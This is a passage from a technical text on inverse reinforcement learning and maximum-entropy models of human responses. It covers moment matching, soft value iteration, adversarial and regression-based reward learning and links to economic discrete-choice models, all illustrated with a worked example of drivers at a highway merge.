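Ziebart and colleagues tested moment matching on flawed demonstrations in a helicopter simulator. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. The true cost was quadratic in the helicopter's state, so the moments to match were averages of squares and products of state variables. They compared moment matching with maximum margin planning, which looks for costs that make the demonstrated behaviour better than every alternative by a clear margin. For each method, they computed the best controller under the learned cost function and evaluated its flights under the true one.

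The margin-based controller performed poorly because no cost function makes the demonstrated flights optimal. The controller from the entropy method did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. This is expected when costs are quadratic, because the fitted random policy matches the demonstrations' expected cost and a controller that is optimal for the learned costs does no worse. The set-up suited the method, since the true cost was a weighted sum of the matched moments. The experiment also tested how well the controller flew, whereas a response model has to predict what people will do. Still, moment matching can cope with behaviour that no useful reward makes optimal, such as the merge drivers'.

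### Moments belong to a machine policy

The weights of −1.10 and −2.60 describe how drivers trade delay against conflict, while the moments describe what happened when those drivers met one particular machine policy. If the machine nudges in 80% of encounters instead of 50%, and drivers respond to each action as before, the weights stay the same but half of all drivers yield, mean delay rises from 0.70 to 1.00 seconds, and mean conflict rises from 0.20 to 0.32.

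The worst-case guarantee stops holding at the same time, even though the drivers have not changed. The delay-only forecast's log-loss rises from 0.65 to 0.74, worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss.

An analyst who reuses the old moments when simulating a new machine policy will get the wrong weights or find that no weights fit. If the new machine nudges 40% of the time, a delay of 0.70 and a conflict of 0.20 imply that drivers yield to 25% of waits and 50% of nudges. If it nudges more than 55% of the time, no driver policy can produce both moments.

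Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, analyse this kind of mismatch for maximum-causal-entropy IRL. They give a condition under which moments gathered in one environment are achievable in another, and a bound on the reward lost through the mismatch. The bound equals the largest one-step reward, times the largest total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, times $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount factor of 0.9, going from 50% to 80% nudging gives a bound of 54 times the largest one-step reward. At that discount factor, the total discounted rewards of two policies can never differ by more than 20 times the largest one-step reward, so the bound is informative only for changes in nudging of less than about 11 percentage points.

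It is better to compute the model's moments under the machine policy that produced the records and fit the weights before substituting the new policy. Even then, the records constrain the model only in situations that arose under the old policy. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, prove this for a service that coordinates several people, such as a routing app. In their example, a learned copy of the service behaves exactly like the original in every situation that arises while people follow its advice, so every moment matches. If one person ignores the advice, the group enters a situation absent from the records, and the copy can give bad advice for the rest of the episode.

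### Reward moments and action-value moments

When an encounter has many steps, the analyst can also choose what kind of quantity to match. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, distinguish reward moments, which concern what happens at each step, from moments of action values. An action value is the total reward expected from taking an action now and following some policy afterwards. The comparison can be off-policy, using the situations people reached in the records, or on-policy, using the situations the model reaches when it runs by itself.

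| What the analyst matches | Situations compared | What this requires | Worst-case loss of reward grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moments | Recorded and simulated | Records and a simulator | $\epsilon T$ |
| Action values, off-policy | Recorded | Records only | $\epsilon T^2$ |
| Action values, on-policy | Simulated | A simulator and people to question | $\epsilon HT$ |

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the average error per step that remains after fitting. $H$, the recoverability constant, is roughly the number of steps a person needs to recover from any mistake. Maximum-entropy IRL matches reward moments, and behaviour cloning falls under off-policy action values.

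Swamy and colleagues explain the difference with a walk along a cliff edge. People never fall, but a walker who takes one wrong step stays at the bottom for good and loses 1 unit per step. Suppose the walk is 100 steps long and a model has a 10% chance of stepping off at the start but otherwise copies people perfectly. In the recorded situations, the model errs only at the first step, so its average error is only 0.001. When the model runs, it loses about 10 units on average. Reward matching also counts the time spent at the bottom, which makes the average error about 0.1. Reducing that to 0.001 requires cutting the chance of falling to 0.1%, which lowers the average loss to 0.1 units.

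Questioning people on-policy helps when mistakes are recoverable. A driver who brakes a little late can make up for it within a few steps, so $H$ is small. Drivers can't recover from a collision, however, so in that case the on-policy bound is as bad as the off-policy one.

Reward matching has its own drawback, because the fit must account for whole sequences of actions. With two actions and 20 steps, there are over a million sequences to consider if every choice leads to a new state, compared with 40 separate options for the action-value methods. Backward planning avoids this growth when many paths lead back to the same states.

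Later work has narrowed the case against cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the error bound does not grow with the number of steps if cloning minimises log-loss, the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model can represent that behaviour. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compares this result with its own experiments and suggests that errors may compound more because of misspecification than because of small samples. Compounding errors therefore remain a concern for a response model, since a few hand-picked features will rarely describe people exactly.

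*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) also strengthens the case for on-policy questioning. It turns the on-policy template into an algorithm that needs to represent only the demonstrator's action values, which are often simpler than the demonstrator's policy. It also proves that records alone cannot give the same benefit without stronger assumptions. In the paper's control tasks, the algorithm outperformed cloning and other methods by the most when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the demonstrator's. Designers of a merging car could question people this way in a driving simulator, but they could not do so using logs.

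### Options that are nearly the same

The exponential form has a weakness that no choice of weights removes. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. An exponential model with the same weights now gives each option a probability of one third, so the predicted chance of driving falls from 50% to 33%, although the commuter has no new reason to stop driving.

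The same thing happens if an analyst of the merge splits yielding into "braked" and "lifted off the accelerator", each with a 2-second delay. With the old weights, predicted yielding rises from 10% to 18% after a wait and from 60% to 75% after a nudge. Refitting restores the 10% and 60% but changes the delay weight from −1.10 to −1.45 per second. Drivers now seem to mind delay a third more, and the prediction for the slower nudge drops from 5% to 2%, only because the analyst listed the actions differently. With continuous movements, where countless paths differ by a few centimetres, the analyst has to make some choice of this kind.

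Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

$$p(\xi)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{R(\phi(\xi))}}{\int s\big(\phi(\xi),\bar\xi\big)\,d\bar\xi}.$$

The similarity $s$ is largest when the paths $\xi$ and $\bar\xi$ have the same features and falls as their features diverge. In the merge, braking and lifting off would share the weight of a single option. The model is now as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to a starting distribution that gives similar actions one share between them, rather than as random as possible over the listed actions. It can still match the moments.

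An online experiment tested the idea with simple drawings of routes around an obstacle. When participants were offered one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left one. Another 37 people saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the standard model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, and the similarity-weighted model predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differed significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in so small a group. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes over the other two.

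Similarity weighting depends on features that capture what people regard as similar, and it did not help in every case. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and Bobu and colleagues inferred their preferences using different random samples of alternative paths. On two of the three tasks, similarity weighting made the results from a single demonstration more consistent across samples. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, it made the results less consistent.

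### Sampling error and slack

The error in an estimated moment shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving the error takes four times as many records. In the merge, the standard errors are about 0.08 seconds for mean delay and 0.035 for mean conflict. These lead to standard errors of about 0.24 for the delay weight and 0.55 for the conflict weight.

Predictions are affected less than weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for rewards linear in the features, the extra log-loss due to sampling falls in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, as does the squared error in the weights. The result also holds under misspecification, where the extra loss is measured against the best model that the features allow. In the merge, with two features and 100 encounters, their large-sample formula gives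 an extra log-loss of about 0.01. Leaving out conflict adds 0.15, which more data cannot reduce. Their measure of error in the weights also discounts mistakes that hardly affect behaviour in the recorded environment, so a weight can remain poorly known if it seldom affects the recorded behaviour.

Since the moments are uncertain, it makes little sense to match them exactly. If none of the 50 drivers had yielded to a waiting car, an exact match would require an infinite weight. The usual answer is to let each model moment differ from the observed one by up to a slack $\varepsilon_k$. The textbook chapter credits Dudík and colleagues with showing that slack in the constraints amounts to regularisation, a penalty on large weights. For slack of this kind, the fit minimises

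$$\text{average log-loss}(\theta) + \sum_k \varepsilon_k\,|\theta_k|.$$

A feature gets a weight of exactly zero if the model already matches the feature's moment to within $\varepsilon_k$ without using it, so the penalty also removes unneeded features from a long list.

In a small sample, allowing a slack of one standard error on each moment of the merge roughly halves both weights and moves the predictions from 10% and 60% to 25% and 53%. A quarter of that slack gives 14% and 58%. Analysts usually choose the amount of slack by checking predictions on encounters they left out of the fit.

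### Learning features from people

Regularisation can discard useless features, but the analyst needs another way to find missing ones. One source is the people whose behaviour the analyst wants to model. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) observe that a feature's importance often depends on circumstances. For example, a robot's distance from the stove matters when the stove is hot but hardly at all when it is off. They show a person two situations and ask in which the robot better respects a single feature, such as this distance. They use the answers to learn an adjusted version of the feature, which they can reuse in many reward functions.

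In simulated kitchen tasks, after an equal number of preliminary questions, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. The simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of adjusted features, as the method assumes. Twelve real participants then taught a robot how far to stay from a person or a stove, and rated the adjusted features above the originals after as few as 25 answers. Ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers. Six participants shared a general pattern for how far to keep a sharp utensil from a person, and the other six had five different patterns among them. A model fitted to pooled records would average over such differences.

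The method refines features that the analyst has already named. In the merge example, it could learn that conflict matters more on a wet road, but only if the analyst had included conflict as a feature and recorded the state of the road.

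## Fitting the weights

After choosing the features, the analyst has to find weights that make the model's moments equal the observed ones. The merge example is small enough to solve by hand. In longer encounters, computing the model's moments for given weights requires solving a planning problem, so the analyst has to search for the weights.

### From constraints to weights

Ziebart and colleagues state the problem as

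$$\max_{\pi}\; H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=c,$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy of the policy $\pi$ and $c$ is the list of observed moments. The machine policy stays fixed as part of the environment. As in the one-step derivation, each moment gets a multiplier:

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta)=H(\pi)+\theta\cdot\Big(E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]-c\Big).$$

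For fixed $\theta$, the dual function $g(\theta)=\max_\pi\Lambda(\pi,\theta)$ is the largest value of $\Lambda$ that any policy can reach. If a policy matches the moments, the bracket is zero and $\Lambda$ equals the policy's entropy. So for any weights, $g(\theta)$ is an upper bound on the entropy of every matching policy, and the analyst looks for the weights that give the lowest bound. If some matching policy gives every action a nonzero probability, the lowest bound equals the highest entropy a matching policy can achieve. This property, called strong duality, means that the search over weights also finds the matching policy with the highest entropy.

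Searching over weights is much easier than searching over policies. There is one weight per feature, but a policy has a separate probability for every action in every state. Gleave and Toyer describe the search as a loop:

1. Treat the current weights as a reward function and compute the policy that maximises reward plus entropy.
2. Run that policy forward to obtain its predicted moments.
3. Add to each weight a step size times the observed moment minus the predicted one.
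4. Repeat until the gaps are negligible.

The third step works because the gradient of $g$ is the predicted moments minus the observed ones. A small change in $\theta$ also changes the best policy, but this has no first-order effect on $\Lambda$ because the policy already maximizes it. To lower $g$, the step therefore moves $\theta$ in the direction of the observed moments minus the predicted ones. If the model's drivers lose more time than real drivers did, the update increases the penalty on delay.

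### Planning backward, counting forward

The first step of the loop is a planning problem. For a single choice among actions with values $Q(a)$, the probabilities that maximise expected value plus entropy are proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$, and the maximum is $\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. Applying this from the last step of an encounter back to the first gives soft value iteration:

$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+E\big[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big],\qquad V_t(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}.$$

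$V$ is zero after the last step. Ordinary value iteration uses the same equations with a maximum in place of the logarithm of the sum. If encounters have no fixed end, the analyst multiplies $V_{t+1}$ by a discount factor below 1 and repeats the calculation until the values converge.

Suppose an approaching driver can either ease off, which loses 2 seconds and ends the encounter, or keep speed and then face the merge as before, where the machine nudges half the time. The weights in this example are −1.10 per second and −2.60 per conflict. Working backward, we first find the value of the merge, which is 0.11 if the machine waits and −1.69 if it nudges. The first value is positive, although no action there earns a positive reward, because it is the sum of an expected reward of −0.22 and an entropy of 0.33. The value of keeping speed is the average of the two, −0.79, and the value of easing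 off is −2.20, so the model predicts that 80% of drivers keep speed.

The forward pass then calculates how many drivers take each path through the encounter. Of every 100 drivers, 20 ease off, 40 meet a waiting machine and 40 meet a nudging one. Of those who meet a waiting machine, 10% yield, compared with 60% of those who meet a nudging one. The analyst compares the predicted moments, 0.96 seconds of delay and 0.16 conflicts per encounter, with the records.

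### Fitting the merge

In the original merge, the driver makes only one choice, so the backward pass applies the exponential formula once. The search below starts from zero weights and uses a step size of 1.

| Weights (delay, conflict) | Yield after wait | Yield after nudge | Predicted moments | Observed minus predicted | Average log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00, 0.25 | −0.30, −0.05 | 0.69 |
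| −0.30, −0.05 | 35% | 37% | 0.72, 0.32 | −0.02, −0.12 | 0.64 |
| −1.10, −2.60 (solution) | 10% | 60% | 0.70, 0.20 | 0, 0 | 0.50 |

The first step almost corrects the delay but makes the conflict worse, because penalising delay makes the model's drivers yield less to everyone, including a machine that has nudged. From there the two weights have to grow together. Near the solution, each step removes only about 3% of the remaining error, so reaching two correct decimals takes well over a hundred steps.

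Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of $g$, does much better. The curvature is the covariance of the features under the model, so it accounts for how changing one weight shifts the other moment. Starting from zero, the weights move to (−0.80, −2.00), then (−1.04, −2.49), then (−1.10, −2.60).

### The same weights by maximum likelihood

Instead of matching moments, an analyst could choose the weights that make the recorded actions most probable, which is the same as minimising average log-loss. For rewards linear in the features, this gives the same answer as moment matching, because the average log-loss derived for the worst-case guarantee, $E[V(s_1)]-\theta\cdot c$, is the dual function $g(\theta)$. Gleave and Toyer prove the equivalence by showing that both approaches change the weights in the same direction. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time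 Guarantees* (2022) adds that, with linear rewards, any point where the search converges is a global optimum.

The equivalence is exact only if the next states in the data occur as often as the dynamics predict. In a finite sample they don't. Suppose the machine flips a fair coin to decide whether to nudge, and by chance it nudged in 60 of 100 encounters. About 3% of such batches have at least that many nudges. Drivers yielded at their usual rates, to 10% of waits and 60% of nudges, so the observed moments are 0.80 and 0.24. If the analyst computes the model's moments with the programmed nudge probability of 50%, matching requires yield rates of 28% for waits and 52% for nudges. Maximum likelihood gives 10% and 60%, because it takes each nudge or wait as it happened and fits only the driver's response.

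In small samples, the analyst should compute the predicted moments from the machine's actual moves or maximise the likelihood directly. In encounters with several steps, however, the likelihood may have more than one peak, a problem the dual function does not have, because the terms that would cancel with unlimited data leave a difference between two convex functions.

With discounting, Gleave and Toyer's equivalence holds for a "discounted likelihood" rather than the ordinary likelihood, which counts all actions equally. The discounted likelihood multiplies the log-probability of the action at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so later actions have less influence.

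The likelihood view also allows rewards that are not weighted sums, such as the output of a neural network. The update then uses the gradient of the reward in place of the features. According to Gleave and Toyer, this seems to work well in practice, but the justification from maximum entropy and matched moments no longer applies.

### Is the problem convex?

In a convex problem, a search that can't improve by small steps has found the best solution. Whether the maximum-entropy problem is convex depends on the variables used to describe the policy. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) use variables that make the negated entropy objective convex and the constraints linear. Gleave and Toyer use different variables, and write that the problem "is not convex in general".

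Gleave and Toyer represent a policy by the probability of each action at each step. Suppose a driver has two chances to ease off, keeps speed the first time with probability $p$ and the second time with probability $q$, and the records show that 25% kept speed throughout. The constraint is $pq=0.25$. The pairs (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint, (0.625, 0.625), gives 0.39, so the set of policies that satisfy the constraint is not convex.

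Ziebart and colleagues use the causally conditioned probability of the whole sequence of actions. The chance of keeping speed throughout is then a single variable, and the constraint sets it to 0.25. Another option is to use occupancy measures, which give the expected number of times each action occurs in each state. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) collects the relevant facts in an appendix: policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one, the expected entropy is concave in the occupancy measure, and the conditions that make an occupancy measure achievable are linear. Strong duality follows, and it carries over to the step-by-step policy.

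The dual function is convex in the weights $\theta$ because it is the maximum of functions that are each linear in $\theta$. This holds when fitting one person's policy against a known machine policy, but convexity can fail when fitting several parties at once.

### When there are too many states

Backward planning avoids listing every possible sequence of actions, but it still visits every state at every step, and the search repeats it for every update of the weights. This is practical for a merge with a few thousand states, but not for a hand moving through space. The hand's position, velocity and acceleration have three coordinates each, and dividing each of the nine coordinates into ten levels gives a billion states.

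The details of the calculation matter even on small problems. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms for the 2008 path-based model compute the required probabilities only approximately, and the original authors confirmed this. Most online implementations copy those algorithms. Snoswell and colleagues replaced them with an exact calculation that splits each path into the part before a given transition, the transition itself and the part after it, then sums over the possible first and last parts recursively. This improved the learned rewards in their experiments. An analyst who downloads code should check its predicted moments on a problem small enough to enumerate every path.

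No grid is needed if we assume that the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and that people's costs are quadratic. $V$ is then quadratic at every step, so the backward pass only updates a few matrices, and the predicted actions are Gaussian. Random dynamics cause no difficulty here because the noise only adds a constant to $V$.

*Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation* (Monfort, Liu and Ziebart, 2015) applied this to hand movements from 120 depth-camera videos of activities such as making cereal and taking medicine. The state consists of the nine coordinates and a constant. One cost matrix covers velocity and acceleration during the movement, and another penalises ending away from the target. Leaving position out of the first matrix lets the model generalise to targets in new places. A forecast requires one set of matrix updates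 per time step, and forecasts with the same duration and target can share these updates.

The drawback is that a Gaussian has a single peak. Drivers at a merge tend either to go or to yield, and a single Gaussian would put its highest probability on a compromise between the two. Monfort and colleagues address this by fitting a separate model for each type of movement, such as reaching or drinking, and using Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type and target as the movement unfolds. The possible types and targets must be listed in advance.

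A Laplace approximation extends the idea to costs that are not quadratic. Write $u$ for a recorded sequence of $d$ continuous actions, $\mathbf g$ for the gradient of total reward at $u$, and $\mathbf H$ for its matrix of second derivatives. Replacing the reward by its quadratic expansion around $u$ makes the normalising integral solvable:

$$\log P(u)\approx \tfrac12\,\mathbf g^{\top}\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf g+\tfrac12\log\det(-\mathbf H)-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi.$$

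At a peak, $\mathbf H$ is negative definite, so the first term penalises weights under which the person could easily have done better by a small change. The second term favours weights that make the peak sharp. The formula does not require finding an optimal policy, but it ignores behaviour far from what was recorded. If a cyclist could pass an obstacle equally well on either side, expanding around a pass on the left leaves out passes on the right, so the approximate probability is twice what it should be. The formula also assumes that the actions determine what happens next, because it normalises over whole sequences of actions.

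### Sampling and adversarial training

When the reward is a neural network and the dynamics are available only as a simulator, the predicted moments are usually estimated from samples. Importance sampling draws behaviour from a convenient distribution $q$ and weights each sample by $e^{R(\tau)}/q(\tau)$ to correct for the difference between $q$ and the model's distribution. Suppose simulated drivers respond to a nudge by flipping a coin, so they yield half the time. With the fitted weights, each yield counts in proportion to $e^{-2.20}=0.111$ and each refusal in proportion to $e^{-2.60}=0.074$, so the weighted share of yields is the correct 60%.

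In long encounters the sample weights become very uneven. If 20 choices in a row each have this ratio of 1.5, the most heavily weighted sequence counts for over 3,000 times as much as the least, so a handful of samples determines the estimate. Guided cost learning, which Gleave and Toyer describe, reduces the problem by running a few steps of reinforcement learning after each change to the reward, to move $q$ toward the behaviour that the new reward predicts. The full method also mixes in an approximation of the demonstrations and uses a specially designed reward network, without which it does not work well.

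This sampling method assumes deterministic dynamics, because the weight depends on a run's total reward, whether that reward came from choice or luck. Reweighting therefore reproduces the 2008 model's optimism about chance outcomes, and drawing more samples only matches that model more closely.

Adversarial methods train a classifier, the discriminator, to tell recorded behaviour from the model's, while the model's policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses the classifier's output as a temporary reward. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) aims to recover a lasting one, through a classifier of the form

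$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

If training succeeds, the classifier can do no better than guess, so $D=\tfrac12$ everywhere and $f(s,a)$ equals the logarithm of the observed policy. In the merge, $f$ would be −2.30 for yielding to a wait and −0.51 for yielding to a nudge, the logarithms of 10% and 60%. These values describe behaviour perfectly but don't separate the effects of delay and conflict. AIRL is guaranteed to extract a reward from $f$ only if the dynamics are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. In the merge, the reward also depends on the action, since yielding and going earn different rewards in the same state. The dynamics aren't deterministic either if people cannot predict the machine's moves.

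Gleave and Toyer also warn that implementations often wrongly treat the reward after an encounter ends as exactly zero. Regardless of the data, the policy then prolongs every encounter if the network can produce only positive rewards, and ends every encounter as soon as it can if the network can produce only negative ones. In one simulated hopping task, a constant positive reward until the robot falls is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. Comparisons between methods are safer when all encounters have the same length.

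### Keeping the policy and reward in step

Adversarial training is fast because it never fully solves the planning problem. The policy takes only a few steps toward each reward before the reward changes, and training often becomes unstable. Recent work tries to keep both this speed and the guarantees of the original loop. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) repeatedly maximise a lower bound on the likelihood, so that in theory each round improves the fit. They report matching or beating leading alternatives on simulated robots and a data set of real animal behaviour.

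Diwan and colleagues return to the dual function. Suppose the current policy is exactly right for the current reward $r$. A classifier estimates how much more often each action occurs in the records than under the model, and the logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by a constant and called $\delta$ here, gives a proposed reward

$$\tilde r=(1-\epsilon)\,r+\epsilon\,\delta.$$

The standard loop would now solve the whole planning problem for $\tilde r$. Diwan and colleagues instead improve the policy only within a trust region, which limits its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy. They prove that the new policy, though not optimal for $\tilde r$, is optimal for the reward given by a smaller step in the same direction, of size $\epsilon/(1+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the multiplier on the trust-region limit. They therefore keep the policy and shorten the reward step to match. With $\epsilon=0.2$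 and $\eta=3$, the smaller step is 0.05.

The proof uses the fact that different rewards can produce the same policy. Penalising departures from the old policy has the same effect as adding $\eta\log\pi_{\text{old}}$ to the reward and rescaling. Since the old policy was optimal for $r$, its logarithm equals $r$ plus a potential. The potential does not affect choices, so dropping it leaves a blend of $\tilde r$ and $r$.

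The experiments covered eight simulated locomotion tasks with 20 random seeds each. Scores were scaled so that the demonstrator gets 1. The average of the middle half of the method's scores was 0.79, against 0.33 for GAIL, the best older method tested, and 0.17 for AIRL. GAIL with the same kind of trust region did poorly, so the gain does not come from cautious policy updates alone. The best-scoring version departs slightly from the theory by enforcing the limit separately in every state. A version closer to the theory scored 0.63.

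The learned rewards also worked better than AIRL's when the environment changed. Diwan and colleagues froze each reward and trained a new policy on it for a simulated four-legged robot with its front legs shortened and disabled. The policy trained on their reward scored 0.89, compared with 0.42 for AIRL's. On a running robot under Martian gravity, their reward produced a score of only 0.30, though AIRL's produced −0.10. The method ran more slowly than GAIL and used about seven times as much graphics memory. Its guarantee of steady improvement is only approximate when neural networks estimate the ratios.

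The theory is attractive for a response model mainly because it allows random dynamics, including a machine that randomises its actions. But the analyst needs a simulator of the scene with the machine in it. Most of the demonstrators were trained controllers, and the scores measure how well the copies performed the task. The scores show that the fitting is more stable, but they don't measure how accurately such a model would predict a driver's next action.

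### Replacing planning with regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) removes the planning loop. The method starts from the logarithm of the observed policy, the quantity AIRL arrives at, which is already a reward that explains the behaviour. An analyst can estimate it with any classifier that predicts actions from states. Other rewards explain the behaviour equally well, so the analyst also supplies a condition, and the method selects the reward that satisfies it.

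The condition fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy $\mu$, as $\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s)$, where $g$ is now a function chosen by the analyst. The simplest case is an anchor, an action whose reward the analyst claims to know in every state. The method, GenPQR, then solves

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\,E\big[Q(s',a')\mid s,a\big],\qquad a'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s'),$$

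and returns $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)Q(s,a')+g(s)$. The equation for $Q$ contains no maximum and no logarithm of a sum, so a short series of ordinary regressions on the recorded transitions solves it. The method needs no simulator and allows random dynamics.

In a simulation with 100 random seeds, GenPQR estimated the reward more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns from the anchor action's records alone at one stage. Both used the same estimated policy. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. When the number of actions rose to 40, which left few records of the anchor, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 and GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR also ran about 30% faster. These tests had deterministic transitions and did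 not include the standard planning loop, so they don't measure what an analyst with a small problem would gain by switching to GenPQR.

The approach has difficulty with actions that people almost never take, because a small error in a tiny probability produces a large error in its logarithm. It also returns a reward for each state and action rather than a weight for each feature, so the analyst still has to relate those rewards to seconds and conflicts to predict the response to a slower nudge.

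*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026), by the same three researchers, adds confidence intervals that are valid in large samples for quantities such as the total reward people would get under a different policy, or if they lost one of their options. They assume that the discount factor is known and that every action has at least some minimum probability.

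The anchor needs the most care. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut prove that it doesn't affect comparisons of policies in the same environment, but it can matter when the dynamics change, and a new machine policy changes the dynamics that people face. In the example of drivers who first ease off or keep speed, an analyst might set the reward for keeping speed or going to zero everywhere. This is wrong only after a nudge, where going risks a conflict. The resulting reward reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly, including the 20% who ease off. If the machine now nudges every time and drivers know it, the true weights imply that this share rises to 37.5%, but the anchored reward predicts that it falls to 14%.

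Data on outcomes can replace a guessed anchor. One simulation with 20 actions included a separate sample of states and noisy reward measurements, without actions. With 5,000 such trajectories, the error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR using a correct anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR. For the merge, such a sample might be drivers' ratings of how unpleasant each encounter was, if the ratings measure the same reward that guides their driving.

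## Deciding whether the weights describe what people want

For the merge, the fit gives weights of −1.10 per second of delay and −2.60 per conflict. The calculation behind these weights doesn't require drivers to want anything, and other accounts of what they want fit the same records equally well. The ratio of the weights therefore doesn't establish that drivers would accept up to 2.4 seconds of delay to avoid a conflict.

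### Two readings of a weight

A weight is a Lagrange multiplier, so it is exactly the rate at which the highest achievable entropy changes as an observed moment changes. If mean delay had been 0.01 seconds higher, with the same mean conflict, that entropy would have been 0.011 higher. This would be true even if the responses came from a random-number generator set to yield 10% of the time after a wait and 60% after a nudge.

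The other reading treats the weight as a preference, so that a lost second is worth −1.10 to a driver. This is a claim about why drivers yield, and it implies how they would respond in situations absent from the records, such as the slower nudge. An analyst who only wants predictions for the recorded merge and machine policy can do without it, as some large applications do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Pranjal Rawat and the economist John Rust, describes a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved route quality by 16–24%. Such a model can recommend good routes without anyone interpreting its parameters as preferences.

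### The same formula in economics

Economists derived the exponential formula from an assumption about preferences, in models of repeated decisions called dynamic discrete choice. In Rust's 1987 version, the value of an action is the sum of $Q(s,a)$, which the analyst can model, and a shock $\varepsilon(a)$, which only the person sees. The person always takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale $\sigma$, the analyst should expect

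$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, this is the maximum-causal-entropy policy.

The difference between two such shocks is less than $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. After a wait, going is worth 2.20 more than yielding, so a driver yields only if the shocks favour yielding by more than 2.20, which happens 10% of the time. After a nudge, yielding is worth 0.41 more than going, so a driver goes only if the shocks favour going by more than 0.41, which happens 40% of the time. On this account no driver makes a mistake, and the one in ten who yields to a waiting machine has a reason that isn't in the log, perhaps a turning just ahead.

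The entropy term here is the average benefit people get from acting on reasons the analyst can't see. The shocks average zero, but people act on the favourable ones. Among the 10% of drivers who yield to a waiting machine, the average shock for yielding is $-\log 0.10$, or 2.30. Among those who go, the average shock for going is 0.11. Over all drivers, the average is 0.33, which is the entropy of a 10–90 choice.

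Rawat and Rust call the two frameworks nearly isomorphic, but the fields explain the randomness differently. IRL adds entropy to the reward as if people valued random behaviour for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should. They mention another derivation, by Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay, in which the formula for a single choice comes from the cost of gathering information.

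Boltzmann rationality, a model popular in robotics, treats the randomness in people's choices as error. It makes an action's probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the action's value if the person chooses optimally from then on. It agrees with the causal-entropy model for a single choice but not over several steps. In the encounter where drivers first choose whether to ease off or keep speed, the causal-entropy model predicted that 80% keep speed. Boltzmann rationality with the same weights and $\beta=1$ predicts 75%, because $Q^*$ does not include an entropy bonus for the later choice.

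The explanation for the shocks also affects estimates of what people gain and lose. Suppose a new rule required drivers to yield to waiting machines. The average driver would lose 2.30 units if the shocks are real reasons, but only 1.98 if they are errors, because in that case the drivers who used to go gained nothing extra from being free to choose.

Both fields make further assumptions that matter for a response model. The standard economic model draws new shocks at every step, but a driver who is late for work stays late throughout the encounter. Researchers also usually assume rational expectations: people's beliefs about what will happen next match the true probabilities. In the merge, drivers would have to know how often the machine nudges. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions also make this assumption, without stating it.

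### What behaviour leaves open

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 how to work backward from choices to values. With $\sigma=1$,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

Hotz and Miller's method first estimates the choice probabilities from the data, then solves a set of linear equations once. Rust's method, like the standard IRL loop, solves the planning problem again for every trial set of weights. Hotz and Miller's method is faster but less precise, because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the weights.

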